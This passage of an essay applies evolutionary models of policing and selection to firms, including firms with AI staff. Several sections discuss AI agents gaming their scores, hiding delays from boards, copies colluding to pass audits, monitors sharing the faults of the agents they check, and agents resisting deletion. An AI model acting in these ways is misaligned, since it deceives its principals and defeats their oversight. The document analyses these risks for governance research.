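With annual promotions, the same process would take 48 years, longer than most careers. Among people it might never happen, because a habit with a 10% advantage slowly dies out if each follower has only a 90% chance of learning it. Software copies the line exactly every time. Patel and Branwen expect exact copying to let competition between firms produce better firms, but exact copying also strengthens selection inside each firm.

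Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts Price's equation to firms with AI staff by dividing selection within the firm into one term for people and another for AI agents. An AI agent's fitness here means things like how widely the firm uses it and how much computing power it gets. Harré notes that firms can change AI agents much faster than people change, and can copy a successful one into many departments at once. Promotions don't limit its spread either, because copies of one agent can do every sales job in the firm, while only one person can be head of sales.

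Harré is nevertheless optimistic, because firms can choose the rules that determine which AI agents spread. He adapts principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage shared resources, such as open monitoring and sanctions that start mildly and end in deactivation. He expects organisations with good rules to do better than others, and their rules to spread as a result.

The numbers support the first part of this argument. If the firm finds and deletes 10% of the gaming AI agents each week, the ratio of gaming to honest agents falls by 1% a week, and the gaming agents gradually disappear. Restarting all the AI staff from saved originals every four weeks would also keep the gaming share below 2%, though the firm would lose whatever the copies had learned. The second part is less reassuring, because competition between firms is slower. Even if firms could copy themselves every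 month and good rules gave them a 10% advantage, those rules would take 48 months to spread from 1% of firms to half, while gaming takes over a firm without them in 48 weeks.

To delete AI agents that game their scores, the firm must also be able to recognise them. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) of an economy in which machines can produce either goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant machines" copy themselves faster than the rest. If nobody can reliably tell the mutants from the machines that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and the economy produces machines but nothing for people to consume. The model is extreme and concerns a whole economy, but a firm that judges its AI staff only by their scores would have the same difficulty telling agents that game the scores from those that work properly.

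### The supplier's interests

A firm that rents its AI staff depends on a supplier that controls the model's weights and can change them for every customer overnight. Kolt points out that because private, for-profit companies develop the most advanced AI agents, those agents are not loyal to their users by default. An agent might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to help train the supplier's next model without the customer ever knowing.

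Suppose a firm spends $20 million a year on AI staff and pays by the amount of computing they use. If they take 5% more steps than the work requires, the firm wastes nearly $1 million a year. This can happen without anyone planning it if the supplier keeps the versions of its model that bring in the most revenue, since some of them may bring in more only because they use more computing than the work requires.

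Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that one supplier could sell pricing software to several competing firms. They report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in both laboratory experiments and real markets. A supplier could profit from selling AI agents that are especially good at keeping prices high. The firms' owners would gain at their customers' expense, so this would not be an agency cost. But it would weaken the competition that Patel relies on to keep AI-run firms in check.

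The following comparison with biology does not come from Kolt or from Hadfield and Koh. Some bacteria that live inside aphids pass only from mother to offspring, so a strain that kills its host before she breeds dies with her. A microbe that spreads from one host to another can do well even if it weakens each of them. A rented model is more like the second kind, because if a customer goes bankrupt, the supplier can rent the same model to the competitor that takes over the business.

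The comparison leaves out contracts and reputation. Incentive pay works on a supplier, which wants money and future customers, even though it doesn't work on an AI agent. The firm could pay a fixed fee so that the supplier bears the cost of any wasted computing, though the supplier might then provide too little computing. The firm could also give the supplier a share of its profits.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which a firm can download, run and modify. The supplier then no longer controls later changes to the firm's copy, but its original training still affects how the model behaves. Owners therefore still have an agency problem, though it may be easier to manage with a few suppliers than with thousands of employees.

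### The people who stay

Human managers may choose AI staff that serve them rather than the firm. Suppose a department head can pick one of two AI analysts that forecast equally well. One reports delays to the board at once, and the other waits for her approval before reporting them. She has a reason to pick the one that waits and recommend it to her friends in other departments. That analyst may spread through the firm because it protects managers, even though it has no private interests.

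Harré's version of Price's equation has two further terms, one linking people's success to the performance of AI agents and the other linking AI agents' success to the performance of people. He mentions that successful people may get better AI tools. The department head's choice shows how such a link could harm the firm. An obedient AI analyst may also be more useful to her than a human one, who might tell someone about a delay or refuse to hide it.

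The firm can prevent this by having someone else choose the AI staff who report on her, much as companies don't let managers appoint their own auditors. It also has to decide whose instructions the AI staff should follow when she and the board disagree. Kolt raises a similar problem with AI agents that create other agents to help them. The helpers may have to choose between the agent that created them and the person it works for.

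Replacing some employees with AI can also make the others more expensive to motivate. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) studies a team whose members work one after another. Each sees whether the person before him did his part, but the boss sees only whether the project succeeds, so she can pay people only for success. Each does his part if the person before him did, and shirks otherwise. Anyone who starts shirking therefore causes everyone after him to shirk too, which makes him less likely to be paid.

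Suppose three people work in turn on a project, and each one's part costs him $1,000 in effort. They are paid only if the project succeeds. It is certain to succeed if all three work, and each shirker halves the chance. If the first person shirks, the other two follow, and the chance of success falls to one in eight. He would lose seven eighths of his expected pay to save $1,000 of effort, so $1,143 is enough to keep him working. The middle person needs $1,333 because only one person would follow him, and the last needs $2,000 because no one would.

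Now suppose an AI agent can do any one of the jobs for $1,000 and never shirks. Replacing the last person looks as if it should save $1,000. But if the first person now shirks, the AI agent at the end will still do its part, so the project has a one in four chance instead of one in eight. Shirking has become less costly for him, and for the middle person too, so both need higher pay:

| Where the AI agent works | First | Middle | Last | Total cost |
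|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $1,143 | $1,333 | $2,000 | $4,476 |
| First | $1,000 (AI) | $1,333 | $2,000 | $4,333 |
| Middle | $2,000 | $1,000 (AI) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Last | $1,333 | $2,000 | $1,000 (AI) | $4,333 |

Replacing the first or last person with an AI agent saves only $143. Replacing the middle person costs more than using no AI agent at all, because it breaks the chain between the other two.

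Cheng and colleagues find that the boss does best by placing the AI agent at random and not telling the others where it is. In this example she would put it first about 45% of the time and last about 55%, which reduces the expected cost to $4,266. In other cases she does best to leave it idle some of the time. She would also prefer an AI agent that can shirk. If an AI agent in last place stopped working whenever the person before it shirked, the other two would again need only $1,143 and $1,333, and the total would fall to $3,476.

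These costs arise only if the boss cannot see who worked. If AI agents could reliably tell her, she could pay each person $1,000 for doing his part and would no longer need employees to watch each other. The costs would also disappear if the firm replaced everyone with AI agents. They are therefore mainly a problem for firms that mix people and AI agents and have not found a better way to monitor the people.

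### When copies are too much alike

Copies of an AI agent can harm a firm even if they all share its goals, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 human loan officers each have a 2% chance of misjudging a new kind of loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than ten get it wrong is less than one in 100,000. If 100 copies of an AI agent with the same error rate all make the same judgment, there is a 2% chance that all 100 get it wrong. The average number of errors is two in both cases, but 100 bad decisions could ruin a bank that would survive ten.

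Hadfield and Koh expect copying to produce correlated errors within and between firms. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning. It wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse.

Similarity also makes it harder for AI agents to check each other. Two independent auditors who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred. If they are copies that overlook the same things, the second catches nothing the first missed. Kolt considers AI monitors promising because people can't keep up with the speed and volume of AI agents' work, but warns that the monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch.

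Copies might also collude. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that can read each other's code before they act, which can let them cooperate even in a single encounter where each would gain by betraying the other. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Such cooperation would help a firm if it stopped two departments from sabotaging each other, but hurt the firm if one copy did the purchasing, another audited the purchases, and both scored better when the audit found nothing. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might cheat in ways that people cannot detect.

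Copies that share the firm's objective would have no reason to collude, because they would have nothing to gain at the firm's expense. But the firm may not be able to confirm that they share its objective if it has to ask other copies. Monitors built on a different supplier's model would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the copies or collude with them. However, the more the firm's AI staff differ, the less it can count on them to cooperate simply because they are alike.

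## Do self-serving behaviours spread inside firms, and what do they cost?

How much a firm could gain from AI staff depends on how much it loses to self-serving behaviour by its human staff, and on whether that behaviour spreads between colleagues or many people give in to the same temptation separately. Some of the best evidence on spread comes from American financial advisers, because regulators keep records of where each adviser has worked and of client complaints. Sales and piecework records are more useful for estimating the size of the loss, because they measure what each person produced.

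### How misconduct passes between colleagues

After the brokerage Stratton Oakmont, notorious for fraud, was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs at other firms, and their new colleagues were soon committing similar frauds. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) tests whether advisers influence one another in this way. Colleagues might also commit similar frauds because dishonest people choose the same employers, or because a lax office tempts everyone who works there.

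The study looked at mergers, which give advisers new colleagues they did not choose. Suppose a firm has honest branches in Boston and Chicago. After a merger, the Boston staff share an office with people who have a history of fraud, while the Chicago staff's new colleagues have no such history. Both groups come from the same firm and went through the same merger, so if the Boston staff then offend more often, their new colleagues are the most likely reason.

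The 2015 version of the paper by Dimmock and colleagues covered 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It counted an adviser as committing fraud if a customer's written complaint against him was neither dismissed nor withdrawn. By this measure, 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. An adviser was 38% more likely to do so if an above-average share of his new colleagues had committed fraud before.

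When Dimmock and colleagues assigned advisers to branches at random 5,000 times, the largest effect this produced was less than half the real one. The result also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. The effect was about as strong among the buying firm's staff as among the staff of the firm it bought, which suggests people were not just reacting to the buyer's lax rules.

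The effect is proportionally large but adds few offenders. Suppose a branch of 20 with one past offender merges with an honest branch of 20. Among advisers with no recent record, 1.65% offended in the three years after a merger. If the honest branch would have offended at that rate anyway, the merger adds about an eighth of an offender on average. The past offender has a 15% chance of offending again. Copying and repetition together therefore produce much less than one new offence for each old one, so misconduct would die out if it had no other sources.

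About nine in ten of the advisers who offended after a merger had clean records for the three years before it. Much misconduct therefore seems to start independently rather than develop from earlier misconduct. The true rate of copying could be higher, though, if complaints identify only some offenders.

For copying to make misconduct more common, employees must also pick up bad behaviour more easily than good. If honest colleagues reformed offenders as easily as offenders corrupted them, a merger would redistribute misconduct without increasing it. In an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers write that honest employees rarely reform offenders, and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn than good.

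The influence seems to pass mainly between peers, which fits poorly with the multilevel view, in which managers often pass their habits on to their deputies. Supervisors with a history of fraud had no significant effect of their own, and excluding all supervisors from the data hardly changed the result.

The study's main weakness as evidence of selection is that it does not follow the offenders' careers. It shows that misconduct can pass from one person to another, but selection would also require offenders to rise faster, stay longer or attract more imitators than honest advisers do, and the study does not show this.

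### Dismissed by one firm, hired by another

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied what happens to financial advisers after misconduct, using data on every adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

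About half of offenders lose their jobs. In a 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who do find another job in the industry. Out of 100 offenders, about 50 keep their jobs, 22 move to another firm and 28 leave the industry (some of whom would have left anyway). Selection inside the firm therefore works against misconduct once it comes to light, but rehiring by other firms undoes part of the effect.

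The firms that hire these advisers tend to have more misconduct on their own records and to pay less, so offenders collect in certain firms. In terms of the four-firm example, this sorting raises relatedness, which should help competition between firms reduce misconduct, provided the firms with the most offenders do badly.

However, such firms persist alongside honest ones. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve customers who cannot judge the advice they get, while others use a good reputation to attract customers who can. Misconduct is most common at firms that serve the general public, and in counties with older, less educated and higher-income residents.

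This makes advisers an imperfect test of the comparison with cheating cells. An adviser who sells a pensioner an unsuitable fund harms the pensioner, but his firm may share the commission. His misconduct is an agency cost only if the firm loses more in fines and departing clients than it earns. Even then, the firm may hesitate to dismiss him. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that much of the money advisers manage follows them when they change firms, which gives them considerable power over their employers.

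### The best seller gets the job

If self-serving habits spread through promotion, firms must promote people for things that do not help the firm. The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, is the idea that people rise until they reach a job they are bad at. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied promotions among 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to manager.

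Salespeople who sold twice as much as otherwise similar colleagues were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, but they made worse managers. Benson and colleagues judged managers by comparing how much the same salespeople sold under each of them. New managers who had sold twice as much as other new managers before promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6%.

That comparison could mislead, because firms may promote a weak seller only if he has some other obvious talent. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many others that month. If a firm cared only about finding good managers, its borderline strong sellers and borderline weak sellers would manage equally well. The strong sellers managed worse, which means firms had held them to a lower standard.

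Benson and colleagues estimate that firms could have had managers who were 30% better, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales. They don't conclude that the firms made a mistake, because the prospect of promotion also makes people work harder. A rough calculation shows how this extra effort could make up for the worse managers. The data contain about 25 salespeople for every one promoted, and a typical manager has five subordinates. If a better manager would raise those five people's sales by 30%, the firm gives up one and a half people's sales for each promotion. It recovers those sales if competing for promotion makes each of the 25 sell 6% more.

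The firms also gave sales less weight in promotions when the new manager would lead a large team, and when salespeople already earned strong commissions. They therefore seem more likely to have accepted the cost as a deliberate trade-off than to have missed it.

The study supports Levinthal's point that a firm's internal rewards can favour traits that hurt it later. But the firm wants sales, so selling a lot is not self-serving in the relevant sense. Benson and colleagues also did not test whether subordinates pick up their manager's habits. The closest thing to a cooperative habit in the data is sharing credit for a sale with colleagues. People who did this more often became better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them for it. Benson and colleagues suggest this may be because workers could fake cooperation by trading credits if sharing them helped people get promoted.

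### Half effort, half different people

The clearest measurement of what a poor contract can cost comes from Safelite, which installs car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, under new managers, it gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to pay for each piece of work. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%. A passage from the paper, quoted in ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, describes data on about 3,000 workers over 19 months. It attributes about half of the gain to the average worker producing more. The rest came from changes in who worked there, as the firm hired more productive people and perhaps kept more of its best ones.

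Lazear's theory explains why both would happen. Under an hourly wage, everyone produces the minimum the firm demands, including people who could easily do more. In an invented example, a firm pays $80 a day and demands two windscreens. A slow installer would need $40 to make up for the effort of fitting them and a fast one only $20, so the fast one is $60 better off. Now the firm offers $40 a windscreen and keeps the $80 guarantee. The slow installer still fits two, but the fast one fits four and earns $160. She would need $80 to make up for the effort, so she is now $80 better off.

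With one installer of each kind, average output rises from two to three because the fast one works harder. Suppose another employer offers the fast installer a job worth $70 to her. She would have taken it under the hourly wage, but now she stays. If the firm also fills its next vacancy with someone equally fast, average output rises again without anyone changing how they work.

The second part of the gain is within-firm selection, since it works through hiring and retention. But the behaviour that became more common was good for the firm, unlike that of cheating cells. The first part needs no selection, because existing staff responded to new terms, as the contract view predicts.

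Not all of the 44% was a loss to the owners. Installers on hourly wages were doing what the firm had asked. Lazear also estimated, in an earlier version of the paper, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), that workers received about half of their individual productivity gains as higher pay. But profits rose too, so he concluded that the old pay system had apparently not been the best available. This is direct evidence against assuming that any remaining agency cost is as small as it can be.

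Lazear also claimed that the results refute the idea that paying for output can reduce output. They refute it for windscreens, which are easy to count, but not for work where the boss can measure only some of the parts. He argued that hourly wages may suit other firms better because they require less monitoring and may lead to higher quality. Results from one firm cannot show how common such large gains are.

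Managers' work is much harder to count, and what performance pay achieves for this work is less clear. *Output-Based Pay* (2003) argues that the usual explanation, that it gives managers an incentive to serve the owners, seems inconsistent with much of the evidence. It proposes selection as an alternative. Managers may know more than investors about a firm's prospects, so a manager willing to stake her pay on the results may be revealing what she knows.

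Dimmock and colleagues put industry-wide fines, settlements and awards for fraud by financial advisers at an average of $718 million a year between 1999 and 2011. The industry's revenue in 2013 was more than $98 billion, so the direct cost was probably less than 1% of revenue. This excludes unreported fraud and the business lost when customers went elsewhere.

The 44% for windscreens, the 30% for sales managers and the fraction of a percent for fraud measure different things, so they cannot be combined into an estimate for the average firm. But they suggest that a badly chosen contract or promotion rule, which involves no cheating, can cost a firm more than dishonesty does.

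### Does competition keep employees honest?

If firms that tolerate self-serving behaviour lose out to firms that don't, employees in competitive industries should be more cooperative. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) tested this in *The origins of human prosociality*, using survey data and an experiment. Their main measure was generalised trust, which surveys assess by asking how far people can trust others in general.

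They found that workers were more trusting if their firms faced more competition. Trust also rose in American states where competition increased, and among people who moved to more competitive industries. In the laboratory, people in groups that faced more competition were more trusting than others.

Of the three survey findings, the one about movers is the most useful because it compares the same people before and after they move. This weakens the argument that competitive industries simply attract trusting people. But movers choose when and where to go, and a new job changes their colleagues and their incentives at the same time.

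In a laboratory game, each person could put money into a common pool or keep it. The University of British Columbia's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* reports that people cooperated more when groups competed, and afterwards said they trusted others more. No group had time to grow, fail or be copied, so selection during the experiment cannot explain the change.

Francois and colleagues regard their results as support for cultural group selection, the idea that more cooperative customs spread because the groups that have them do better. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* describes three ways this can happen. Cooperative groups may grow faster, be copied by other groups, or win direct contests for resources. Only the third predicts that people will behave differently when there is a direct contest. If growth or copying had made people cooperative, they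 should be about as cooperative without a rival as with one.

A quick response to a rival may be a tendency people evolved long ago, or only a reaction to the stakes, so it is not evidence of selection among present-day firms. Francois and colleagues concede, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Does Competition Increases Trust?* (2022), that such a short experiment seems unlikely to have a permanent effect, but they suggest that years in a competitive workplace might.

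Trust in strangers also differs from honesty at work, since a person can think well of people in general and still pad her expenses. Other research on competition and trust is mixed. According to *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, competition can make people more reliable when others know their record and can choose whom to deal with, but it can also weaken moral restraint by encouraging people to think about what they can gain from a deal. A firm in a competitive market may therefore attract either more honest staff or more ruthless ones, depending on what its customers can see.

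David Sloan Wilson concludes that selection inside firms must be working against treating employees well. In *How Putting Shareholders First Harms Investors, Corporations, and the Public* (Wilson and Stout), he cites a 1996 study by Welbourne and Andrews of 136 companies that had just gone public. He says the companies that survived the next five years were, by a wide margin, those that treated their employees best. If competition spread good practices, he argues, all firms would have treated their staff well long ago.

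A simpler explanation for the survival gap could be that companies with good prospects can afford to treat their staff well and are also more likely to survive. And if good treatment does help firms survive, it could still be rare because firms copy one another badly, or because new firms keep starting without it. Wilson's explanation is possible, but the survival figures are no stronger evidence for it than for these alternatives.

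The legal scholar Lynn Stout, whom Wilson interviews, blames shareholders rather than employees. She argues that some investors make money by pressing companies to raise their share price quickly, and that this often harms the companies in the long run. If she is right, removing employees' private interests would not protect a firm from its investors, and more obedient managers might make things worse.

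### What data would separate selection from incentives

Suppose a bank with 100 advisers abolishes sales commissions. Before the change, 40 of them pushed unsuitable products, and two years later 25 do. In those two years, ten advisers left, four of whom had pushed such products, and ten joined, one of whom does so now. Among the 90 who stayed, the number fell from 36 to 24. Changes in behaviour among those who stayed therefore account for 12 of the total fall of 15, and turnover accounts for the other three.

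Lazear's split of the Safelite gain is an example. A quick change that happens mostly among people who stay would favour the contract view over the multilevel view.

This calculation would not be enough, because the 12 who changed may have copied one another. The bank would also have to compare advisers who got new colleagues with similar advisers who didn't, as Dimmock and colleagues did with mergers. Following people who move to a firm with different pay would help too. Those who adjust within weeks were probably responding to the terms of the job, while those who keep their old habits for years brought those habits with them.

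Whether promotion spreads cheating needs a separate test. Researchers could link complaint records to records of who managed whom, then compare the subordinates of managers who cheated on their way up with those of equally successful managers who did not. If promoted cheats pass on their habits, their subordinates should start to cheat more often and continue after the manager leaves. The firms where this happens should also perform worse than similar firms, or the habit would not count as cheating against the firm.

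The hardest part is observing cheats before they are caught. A complaint can arrive years after the sale that caused it, and by then the adviser may have been promoted because of that sale. Half of the offenders Egan and colleagues studied lost their jobs, but their misconduct may have helped their careers before it was discovered.

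## What keeps cells in line, and whether firms have anything like it

Most of the financial advisers in those studies drew no complaints, although many could have earned more by misleading their customers. Most cells in a body likewise stop dividing when they should. But bodies and firms may restrain their parts in quite different ways. If cells behave mainly because they share the same interests, staffing a firm with copies of one AI agent could make it much more like an organism, but if cells behave mainly because they are policed, AI staff would need policing too.

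### Why relatives take less

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asks how small competing units ever merged into larger ones, when a unit that took from the group without contributing should have outcompeted the rest. At its simplest, his model needs only two quantities. Let *z* be how selfishly one member behaves, and let *Z* be the average in her group, including herself. A selfish member gets a larger share of what the group has, but selfishness also shrinks the total. Her success is her share multiplied by the group's productivity:

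*w* = (*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

If everyone has a *z* of 0.5, each member's success is 0.5. In a large group of strangers, a member who raises hers to 0.6 hardly changes the average, so her success rises to 0.6.

Relatives differ from strangers because they tend to share the same inherited tendencies. If relatedness is *r*, a member who is slightly more selfish than the population lives in a group whose average is higher by *r* times as much. Each extra unit of selfishness adds (1 − *Z*)/*Z* to her success through a larger share, and the greater selfishness of her relatives subtracts *r*/*Z*. Selfishness stops increasing when the two are equal:

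(1 − *Z*)/*Z* = *r*/*Z*, so *Z* = 1 − *r*

| Relatedness | Selfishness at equilibrium | Group productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a relatedness of 0.5, a member who raises her selfishness from 0.5 to 0.6 belongs to a group that averages 0.55. Her success is then 0.49, slightly less than before.

Relatedness never reaches zero in this model, because each member is part of her own group. Frank (2003) notes in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that it is 1/*n* in a group of *n* unrelated members, so ten strangers have a relatedness of 0.1 and lose 90% of what they could produce. Müller and Wärneryd's ten partners also wasted 90% of their surplus, although their behavior came from calculating their own gain and not from selection. In both models, each member bears only a tenth of the harm she does to the group.

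### What policing adds

In the fuller version of the model, members can also police one another, suppressing selfishness at some loss to themselves. If they suppress half of it, the group divides half of its resources equally and leaves the other half open to competition. Frank finds that policing starts to spread where there was none when *r* < 1 − *c*, where *r* is the group's relatedness and *c* is the loss to the member who polices. If *c* is 0.3, this happens only in groups with a relatedness below 0.7.

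Unrelated members therefore benefit more from policing than close relatives do. Relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would use more of their resources than it would protect. In an unrelated group, productivity is so low that a member gives up little by putting effort into policing. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, used explicit genetic models and found that relatedness also favours policing by strengthening selection between groups. But they too found that lower relatedness can favour more policing when competition and policing influence each other.

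Partial policing achieves surprisingly little if selfish behaviour costs nothing in itself. In that case Frank's formula gives a productivity of *r*/(1 − *a*(1 − *r*)), where *a* is the fraction of selfishness that the police suppress. For ten unrelated members, before they pay for the policing, the results are:

| Selfishness suppressed | Selfish effort of each member | Group productivity |
|---|---|---|
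| None | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 90% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 99% | 8.3 | 92% |

Members respond to the police by trying harder, and the police offset most of the extra effort. Frank compares the members to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. Similarly, a group that suddenly lost its police would be worse off than one that never had any.

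Selfish effort can fall instead when cheating is hard work. An employee who only has to type a false figure into an expense form may respond to an audit by typing a more plausible one. If she has to forge a hotel bill and persuade a colleague to sign it, she may give up. An audit can therefore do more by making cheating harder than by catching a few more cheats.

Frank also finds that when some members are stronger or richer than others, they do most of the policing, because it takes a smaller fraction of their resources. Firms fit this pattern, since owners and senior managers do most of the checking. But senior managers can also do the most damage, and few people above them can check their conduct.

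### How bees and chromosomes are kept honest

Worker honeybees can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat many of these eggs, probably because honeybee queens mate with many males. On Frank's scale, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) to other workers' sons, where *n* is the queen's effective number of mates. If the queen mates once, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.75, and workers do best to leave each other's eggs alone. If she mates ten times, it is only 0.30, and they do best to eat the eggs and make room for the queen's.

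Workers sometimes produce many of the males in species whose queens mate once, but rarely in species whose queens mate several times, which fits this explanation.

A honeybee worker is still more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she would gain by laying eggs herself while eating everyone else's. But when thousands of workers eat each other's eggs, laying them is hardly worthwhile. According to West and colleagues, this policing works so well in honeybees that selection now favours workers that don't try to reproduce.

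This arrangement does not require any bee to act for the good of the hive. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing is therefore a cause of colony-level adaptation, not an example of it. Salespeople who compete for a fixed bonus may also check each other's claims out of self-interest. But Frank warns that this kind of policing shifts reproduction from one class to another without necessarily making the group more productive. Checking among salespeople may likewise only move the bonus from one person to another.

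Chromosomes are restrained differently. When a body makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of getting into any one of them. As long as the odds are equal, a chromosome can leave more copies only if the body has more offspring. Frank compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people would choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will have. Some chromosomes bias the odds in their own favour, but other genes gain by suppressing them.

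Fixed pay scales work in a similar way. If a clerk's next raise depends only on her years of service, she gains nothing by taking credit for a colleague's work. But she also gains nothing by working harder, unless the firm's success raises everyone's pay. Even then, she gets only a tiny part of what she adds. This problem doesn't arise with chromosomes, because they have no effort to withhold.

### One cell, or one pair of parents

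When a body grows from a single cell, its cells start with a relatedness of 1. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this start to strict monogamy in insects. Colonies with sterile workers evolved only where each queen mated with one male and never again. A worker's relatedness to her siblings is then one half, the same as to her own offspring, so she passes on as many genes by raising a sibling as by raising her own young.

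Interests can therefore coincide even when genes differ. Lawyers who split their firm's profits equally are in a similar position, since none of them earns more by claiming a client that a partner brought in. But as with Holmstrom's ten partners, equal shares do not stop them from shirking.

Many animals also separate their reproductive cells from the rest early in development, so a skin cell that multiplies faster than its neighbours gains no extra descendants in the animal's offspring. In firms, by contrast, almost any manager can pass on her way of working by training newcomers and choosing deputies who share it.

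### Why clonal bodies still get cancer

The cells of a body are genetically identical only at the start, because every division can introduce mutations. With a relatedness of 1, a selfish tendency inherited from the egg gives a cell no advantage, since every other cell has it too. But a new mutation can still make one cell selfish, and that cell's descendants can spread until they kill the body.

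*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that there was no conflict when multicellular life began, because the first groups were small and clonal, and that conflict became important only later. One reason may be that larger bodies take more cell divisions to build. If one division in a billion frees a cell from its normal limits, a clump of 100 cells will almost never contain such a cell, but growing a body of ten trillion cells will produce about ten thousand of them.

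Selection between bodies cannot eliminate these mutations, because they arise afresh in each body, but it can favour defences against them. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, models one such defence, the early separation of the reproductive cells. In his example, each division has a 0.3% chance of turning a cooperative cell into a defector, and defectors divide 10% faster. After 40 divisions, a line of cells has about an 11% chance of having mutated, even ignoring the defectors' faster growth. If the body sets aside reproductive cells that divide only five times, their chance of having mutated is 1.5%.

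In the model, a gene that sets these cells aside spreads through the population, and cooperation rises from almost nothing to over 90%. The direction of the change matters more than its size, because the model uses a mutation rate far higher than is usual for a single gene, and Michod presents his models as aids to understanding.

Setting reproductive cells aside protects the next generation, but the other cells can still turn cancerous. Michod also considers policing between cells, a fixed body size and programmed cell death, in which a damaged cell destroys itself. Each defence either reduces the defecting cells' advantage or gives them less time to use it. Bodies need these defences even though their cells started out as perfect copies, which suggests that copies of an AI agent would also need some defence once their instructions and memories begin to differ.

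### When a group counts as an organism

Queller and Strassmann define an organism by high cooperation and low conflict, and they place groups on a graph with one axis for each, as Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues describe. The two axes matter because a group can have little cooperation and little conflict at the same time. In an office where people rarely quarrel but do little work, removing private interests would end the few remaining quarrels but might not get any more work done.

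Gardner and Grafen set a stricter test for treating a group as if it were pursuing its own reproductive success. Six mathematical links between natural selection and that success must hold. One link is that no rare variant can spread once every group is doing as well as it can. Another is that if all groups fall equally short, at least one variant could spread and improve them.

All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members. Four hold if something completely represses competition among members who differ, and none holds for other groups. The other two fail under repression because a better group may need a particular combination of members. For example, a restaurant may gain nothing from one waiter who knows a better ordering system if the cooks have never used it. Gardner and Grafen accept that real groups never meet the conditions perfectly, but think the idea is still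 useful where selection within the group is negligible.

In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) extend the test to insect colonies in which only one queen reproduces. All six links hold, even if the workers are not closely related to her. But if workers' genes influence what the colony does, their relatedness to the queen must be above zero, because otherwise she cannot pass on the genes behind a useful change in their behaviour. If workers can reproduce, or the colony has several queens, all six links fail. Colonies that meet the conditions are rare, and Twyman and Gardner mention only some stingless bees and ants.

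An AI-run firm that kept restarting its staff from one saved original, as Shulman proposes, could come close to these conditions. The original would serve as the queen, and the copies could not pass on bad habits. Hanson objects that they could not pass on useful discoveries either. If the firm adds what the copies learn to the original, it improves its staff but also gives the copies a way to reproduce.

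### The nearest counterparts in firms

Human firms also restrain self-interest through routines, which the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described as a truce between people whose interests differ. A sales department may dislike the warehouse's Thursday deadline for orders but accept it because the warehouse tolerates last-minute changes on Fridays. Neither side wants to reopen the question and risk losing what it has. Like a limit on cell division, the truce works without constant supervision. But it can also keep a bad deadline in place for years, and it can end suddenly when the firm reorganises.

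| Device in bodies and colonies | Nearest counterpart in a human firm | Nearest counterpart in a firm with AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from a single cell | Careful hiring and long training. Weak, because people arrive with habits and interests of their own. | Copies of one AI agent. Close at first, but weaker as their instructions and memories diverge. |
| Equal odds for paired chromosomes | Fixed pay scales and promotion by seniority. Weak, because they also remove a reason to work. | Equal use of every version, whatever its score. Weak, because the firm can no longer favour better versions. |
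| Workers that eat each other's eggs | Audits, and colleagues who report cheating. Partial, because many dismissed cheats find another employer. | AI monitors. Weak if they are copies of the AI agents they check. |
| Separate reproductive cells | A board or personnel office that controls promotions. Weak, because managers still train their own deputies. | A saved original for all copies. Close, unless the copies' changes go back into it. |
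| Limits on cell division | Routines that people accept as a truce. Weak, because a reorganisation can end them. | Fixed limits on budgets and computing. Weak if AI staff can change them. |
| Self-destruction of damaged cells | Resignation after a serious failure. Very weak, because few people volunteer. | Deletion on a schedule. Close, unless an AI agent's task gives it a reason to avoid deletion. |

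Human firms have a rough counterpart to every device in the table, but most of these counterparts are weak. Policing is the strongest, and firms rely mainly on it and on pay.

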